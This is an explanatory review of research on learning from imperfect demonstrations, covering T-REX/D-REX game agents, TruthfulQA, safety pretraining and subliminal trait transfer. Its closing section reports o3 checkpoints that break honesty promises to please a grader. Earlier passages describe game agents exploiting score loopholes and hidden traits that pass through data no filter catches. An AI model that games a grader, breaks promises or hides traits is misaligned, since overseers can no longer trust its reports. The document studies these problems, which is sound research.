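Chan and colleagues found that errors can make aims easier to infer if the program knows what kind of errors to expect. In one of their examples, a car has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans well merges the same way whether or not they care about speed, so the program can't infer that preference from the manoeuvre. But a short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road.

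A program had to infer which of four possible preferences each simulated driver had. The probability in the table is a geometric average, and pure guessing would give 25%.

| How many steps ahead the driver plans | Probability given to the true preference |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

The program learned almost nothing from watching the best planners. Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments, including optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Seven of them, when set to their most helpful strength, made inference more accurate than perfect rationality did. Many other settings made it less accurate, especially extreme ones.

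The benefit depends on having roughly the right model of the errors. When the program used the exponential model for people with systematic biases, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to do better than the exponential model. These results come from simulated people whose biases the researchers had chosen, while real people have a mixture of biases, some of them undiscovered.

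### Learning from ranked games

Instead of modelling each error, a method can ask which recordings are better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced such a method, called T-REX. It needs several recordings ranked from worst to best, and works in two stages:

1. A network learns to give each screen a reward, so that the rewards add up to more in better games. If $\hat r(s)$ is the reward for screen $s$, the network predicts that game $j$ is better than game $i$ with probability

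$$\frac{e^{\sum_{s \in j} \hat r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s \in i} \hat r(s)} + e^{\sum_{s \in j} \hat r(s)}}$$

2. A new agent learns by reinforcement learning to collect as much of this reward as it can.

If players destroy more bricks in the better games, for example, the network can learn to reward destroying bricks. An agent may then destroy more of them than any demonstrator did.

For the main Atari tests, the team used 12 playthroughs of each game by a program at different stages of its training, ranked by true score. The network mostly learned from thousands of pairs of short clips. The team covered the on-screen score and number of lives so that the network couldn't simply read them.

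Later that year, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which makes its own ranking. It clones the demonstrator, then has the clone play with different amounts of random action. For Atari, the researchers trained the clone on 10 games and used it to generate 100 more, replacing between 2% and 100% of its actions with random ones. D-REX ranks games with more randomness lower, on the assumption that randomness makes play worse, and passes the ranked games to T-REX.

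| Game | Best game given to T-REX | T-REX agent | Best game given to D-REX | D-REX agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

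T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX in six of seven. In the D-REX study, plain cloning beat the best demonstration only in Q*bert. The study tested whether D-REX was merely learning to stay alive by training another agent with one point for every time step. That agent did better than D-REX only in Pong. In Enduro and Seaquest, it could prolong the game by doing nothing.

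The failures show how a learned reward can go wrong. In Pong, T-REX's learned reward favored long, close games. In Hero, which involves finding a way through a maze, destroying walls and rescuing people, T-REX scored nothing. Its enormous Q*bert score came from repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained. D-REX's Q*bert agent used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, which it also hadn't copied from its demonstrator.

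The T-REX team also used recordings of human beginners, again ranked by score.

| Game | Best human game | T-REX agent |
|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Q*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |

The agent surpassed the beginners in three games, which is good evidence that an agent can learn more from ranked human play than how to copy it. The other two games, like Hero, involve mazes and several competing objectives.

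### What a ranking adds

A ranking adds a judgement about results to the record of moves. If an accurate ranking places most of the chess players who captured the pawn near the bottom, T-REX can learn that the positions after the capture are bad, even though 70% of players chose it. A ranking also rules out the possibility that the player wants nothing, because a reward of zero everywhere would score every game the same.

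The D-REX paper gives a theoretical reason why comparisons are useful. An expert's choice shows which action is best but may not show whether the others are slightly worse or disastrous. Comparing the other outcomes helps show this. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, each suitably random comparison rules out about half of the remaining wrong weights, so seven comparisons rule out about 99%.

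D-REX ranks play without a judge by assuming that the demonstrator plays better than chance, so replacing the demonstrator's actions with random ones makes the play worse. For a player who wanted to lose but usually won, random play would be an improvement, so this assumption rules out that explanation of the demonstrator's play from the start. Armstrong and Mindermann would call it a normative assumption.

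The same assumption can preserve mistakes that players share. If a clone captures the pawn 70% of the time, replacing half its moves with random ones will roughly halve that rate. The capture will then be more common in the games that D-REX ranks as better, so the method may learn to reward it. Ranking the games by their actual results would avoid this.

T-REX doesn't need perfect rankings. In a simulated hopping task, it still worked well with about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. The team also paid online workers to compare pairs of Atari demonstrations, with six answers for each pair. The majority answer was right for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. In Enduro, where the workers were least accurate, the agent scored almost nothing.

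In robot-walking tasks, ranking a learner's attempts from earliest to latest often worked about as well as ranking them by score. Researchers could try this with a human player's early and late games, though it might also reward bad habits the player picked up over time.

Pan and colleagues, whose later method sorts good actions from bad by comparing demonstrators, note that more noise may not steadily worsen play in complex tasks. They also point out that T-REX and D-REX finish learning the reward before training the agent. The agent may then reach situations that no recording contained, where the learned reward can be wrong.

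### Why games make this look easier than it is

T-REX's successes depended on the game's score. The researchers used it to rank the demonstrations, measure the agents and choose the best of three training runs for the results above. Even the online workers received a short description of the game's goal, so they were judging how well someone had pursued an aim they already knew.

There is no comparable number for what a person values. Chan and colleagues give this as one reason they simulated people instead of studying real ones. Researchers who observed people's behaviour and asked them for their true rewards would have to decide whether to believe the answers. A wrong theory of human bias could then appear to pass the test.

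A score can also be a poor guide to what a player wants, even in a game. A parent may deliberately leave a queen undefended so that a child can win. Stockfish would score the move as a blunder, and a ranking by results would put the game near the bottom. From that ranking, T-REX would learn to avoid what the parent was trying to do.

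## Do the same remedies work on models trained on human text?

Most writing has no equivalent of a chess game's result, which is itself misleading when a parent lets a child win. But a language model starts out much like a cloned game player. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text that people wrote, using the same loss as behaviour cloning with tokens in place of moves. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

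People write for many different reasons. A novelist who has a character kill a vampire with a stake hasn't made a mistake, but GPT-3 did when it recommended this as a reasonable defence in real life. Developers can't sort novels, jokes and repair manuals by who won, as they can game records, so they have to decide which faults matter and find a way to detect them. They would still have to make this decision if they tried to infer each writer's aim from the text, because any aim can fit any behaviour.

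### Falsehoods that many people repeat

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) distinguished two kinds of false answer. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 gave 14,812 instead of 152,643. People are unlikely to have written this often, so it was probably a copying error. Other false answers, which they called "imitative falsehoods", are common in the training text and are therefore inherited flaws. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to make fewer copying errors but produce more imitative falsehoods, because they predict their training text better.

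TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers tested the first batch on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without this check. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of the questions. The best model, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, scored 58%.

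Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same type. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

The scoring somewhat favoured small models, because it counted "No comment" and irrelevant remarks as truthful. But larger models also did worse than small ones on a multiple-choice version, where vagueness couldn't help, and better on similarly worded questions that didn't involve a misconception. Together, these results are good evidence that the larger models had inherited more human falsehoods.

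We would expect this from the gameplay evidence, because a model that imitates players more closely should repeat their shared mistakes more reliably. Lin and colleagues also had the models always choose the most probable token, which reinforces such mistakes.

It doesn't predict the later results. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on other tasks where larger models had done worse. Across ten tasks, average performance fell with size and then rose again. The developers' 2025 update to TruthfulQA, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, reports that truthfulness now seems to improve with size even in models that have only been through pretraining. Models with further training are substantially more truthful than pretrained-only models of similar ability.

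Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared published scores for 63 pretrained models. In one family of eight models, truthfulness fell almost exactly in step as scores on a reasoning test rose, but among larger models from several families the two scores rose together. The model size at which the relationship reversed ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another. Two families trained on more carefully selected text showed no decline.

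Size can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3 did badly at 175 billion parameters, far above all these turning points. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two much smaller models trained to follow instructions scored 61.1% and 76.1% on the same 817 questions, although a language model judged those answers. Better training text and later training probably account for much of the improvement. Newer models may also be better at distinguishing questions that call for fact from those that call for folklore, much as Maia-2 predicts different moves for players with different ratings.

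### Removing harmful text

The simplest remedy is to delete the bad examples, as developers do when they keep only the best games. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining* on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They used automatic classifiers to rate web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), then pretrained models on different selections of those pages.

The team next trained each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They then trained it on mathematics problems, because even harmless extra training can weaken a model's refusals. Afterward, they measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

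| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With pages rated 1–3 rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on pages rated 4–5 as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons based on harmful pages as well | 20.0% |
| With tags marking harmful text as well | About 8% |

Training the model on only the safest text made it less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the many facts and subjects missing from the safest pages could also have affected the result.

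The gameplay evidence predicts a drawback of this kind, because a clone trained only on the best games may see few examples of recovering from trouble. The refusals resemble the corrections in DAgger in that both show a model what to do in a bad situation. The two tests differ, though. A racing clone can't copy a shortcut it has never seen, whereas Maini and colleagues measured whether a model would comply with harmful requests.

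Filters also depend on accurate labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sentences are insults and a classifier removes 45 of them. About 0.5% of the remaining sentences are still insults, and a model that copies the text accurately will produce insults at that rate. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that wrong labels make filtering substantially worse, though even a poor classifier can make a good filter if developers use it correctly.

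Deleting text may also limit what a model can do. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large enough models, trained for long enough, performed better when trained on unfiltered web text than on any filtered version. This result concerned general performance, not safety. Another option is to add good examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that mixing synthetic text into pretraining made models better aligned, apparently with no need to filter the rest for alignment.

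### Why some toxic text can help

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the training data of models with one billion parameters. They combined a fixed amount of cleaned web text with posts from 4chan, an online forum known for its offensive content. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points, and the team trained two models at each level.

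They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table shows how toxic the models' output was, on a scale from 0 to 100, in a test that includes hostile remarks about various groups of people.

| Later treatment | Clean text only | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.27 | 37.62 |
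| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Training on the 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic, as expected if models imitate their training data. But after every treatment, the model trained on the posts was less toxic than the one trained without them. The difference was small for fine-tuning and large for steering, which changes the network's internal activity while it generates text.

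The proposed explanation starts from the fact that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. It therefore represents some of them along overlapping directions. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

To steer a model away from toxicity, developers find the direction for toxicity in its internal activity and push the activity the opposite way. If that direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for a harmless concept, a push of 10 units also shifts the harmless concept by 8 units. With an overlap of 0.3, the same push shifts the concept by only 3 units, so developers can push harder before they damage the model's other abilities.

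In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the team added examples of it. In the language models, simple classifiers trained to detect toxicity from internal activity were slightly but significantly more accurate when the model's training data included 4chan posts. With weak steering, the model trained with 4chan text was less toxic in the test above than the clean model was with strong steering. It also predicted ordinary web text better, with a loss of 2.65 against 2.88. At the same strength, however, steering harmed its predictions at least as much as the clean model's. Strong steering raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, and the clean model's from 2.60 to 2.88.

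The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The classifiers' accuracy fits it, but if the direction were less entangled, equally strong steering should have done less harm. The models trained on 4chan posts also had more training text overall, because the team kept the amount of clean text constant. The benefit of steering shrank once the posts exceeded 10%, and the best share of posts may differ for larger models.

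The gameplay evidence partly predicts this result. Metamon's critic also learned from deliberately weak play. In both cases, bad examples helped because a later step used them to identify what to avoid. The game experiments don't show whether the bad examples also made a fault easier to find inside the network.

### Labelling text instead of deleting it

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept the bad text but labelled it, a method they call conditional training. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the team put a "good" or "bad" marker before the sentence based on its score. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" marker. They compare this to asking a Decision Transformer for a high score.

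The models had 124 million parameters and learned from 3.32 billion tokens. Labelling reduced the average toxicity score of their output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The score is the probability of toxicity estimated by the same classifier that supplied the labels, so it wouldn't reflect any toxicity that the classifier can't recognise. Labels of this kind also wouldn't affect an inoffensive falsehood, such as the one about the broken mirror.

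The team also tried to stop models from revealing personal information and from breaking the usual style rules for Python code. Filtering was the best or second-best at reducing the fault in all three tests, but in two of them it harmed the model's general ability more than any other method did. Labelling usually preserved that ability, although it did less well on tests of writing working code.

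The gameplay evidence suggests that both filtering and labels should reduce the fault, because a model conditioned on winning should learn the same probabilities as one trained only on the winners' games. It gave less reason to expect labels to work better than filtering, which did at least as well as the Decision Transformer in the robot tasks that Omori and colleagues studied. Labels may work better in text because they keep the sentences that filtering discards, which can still teach a model grammar and facts.

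Another result conflicts with the gameplay evidence. In Pokémon, weighting each action by its advantage beat plain cloning. Korbak and colleagues tried a similar weighting, but it reduced the faults only slightly and made the models considerably less capable. One possible reason is that a critic is most useful for tracing a later defeat back to the move that caused it. The text experiments didn't need this, because the classifier scored each sentence or line directly.

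Labelled and filtered models were both fairly resistant to prompts designed to provoke them, though even the labelled models gave worse answers with each of ten rounds of increasingly effective prompts. This resistance seems to contradict Maini and colleagues' finding that the safest text produced a less safe model. The studies differ in model size, the faults they tested and the training that followed, and it is unclear which difference explains the apparent contradiction.

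Labels appear to work best when developers use them from the start. When Korbak and colleagues added them only for the second half of training, the score for revealing personal information was 0.0018, compared with 0.0013 when they used them throughout. *Safety Pretraining* reports a larger difference for its harm tags. About 30% of harmful requests succeeded if the model saw the tags only during later training, compared with about 8% if it also saw them in pretraining. None of the game studies compared early with late labelling.

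*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on a much larger scale, with the aim of making models more capable. A language model rated the quality of documents on a five-level scale. The team pretrained a model with 7.5 billion parameters, attaching the ratings only to documents about mathematics and code. It averaged 48.7 on eight tests, against 43.1 for a model that saw no labels. In other runs, a labelled model did about as well as an ordinary one when nobody asked it for high quality, so the request seems to make the difference.

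The results were more mixed for a model that had already trained on 18 trillion tokens. After further training with labels, it scored 10.3 points higher on one coding test and 4.7 points lower on another than it did after further training without them.

### Traits that no filter can see

Filters and labels work only if somebody can detect the fault in the text. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up another model's trait from text that shows no visible sign of it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

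1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train a student on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it sometimes answers "cat".

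The original explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose the trait amounts to a small change $\Delta$ in the teacher's weights. This changes the teacher's outputs by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by $\delta = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is a positive number that sets the size of the step. Then

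$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So whatever the training text is about, the student's weights can't move in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, and they will normally move at least partly in the same direction. The argument doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will carry over, and it fails if the student starts from different weights, because $J$ is then different.

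Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that shared starting weights make the effect much stronger but aren't necessary. They gave small models a preference for an animal and had them write lists of numbers. The table shows how often a student preferred the animal more than every comparison student did, and how much its preference typically rose in those cases.

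| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Typical rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

When students instead learned directly from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, sharing a starting model gave no consistent advantage.

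The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At one setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same opening instruction as in training, but in 12.9% without it. That is not far above the 8.9% for a model with no such training. They also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added ones. Tang and colleagues did observe it when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model.

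Animal preferences are harmless, but a student might pick up a worse trait in the same way. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes several related effects in which a person or language model checking the training text finds little or no trace of the bias.

These experiments used text written by models, so they don't show that people pass on hidden traits through their writing. A human author also has no starting weights to share with a model. The experiments on human games therefore provide no evidence about this kind of transfer. Systems such as Metamon's agents, which increasingly learn from battles between other agents, would be a better comparison, but none of the studies of those systems tested for hidden traits.

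### Learning to please the grader

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models. Since text has no final score, they need a grader, usually a program that checks or rates the answers. A model can learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly, even when its developers want something else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership prefers finishing the task.

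Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The documents' description of the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in the run and 78 points late in the run. This is strong evidence that the late version was far more sensitive to the grader's preferences. Across 14 sets of coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some sets than others. The results don't show how the released o3 behaves, because the team tested versions without safety training.

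Some of this tendency may have come from human text, since people also tell examiners what they want to hear. But pretraining can't explain why it grew during the run, so reward training must have strengthened it or created much of it.

The gameplay evidence suggests that reward training can produce a new flaw. Metamon's agents, for example, prolonged lost battles because healing earned a small reward. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. The game experiments don't show whether an agent would learn to predict a grader's preferences and change its behaviour to suit them. In chess, fixed rules determine the winner, so there is no grader whose preferences a program could learn.
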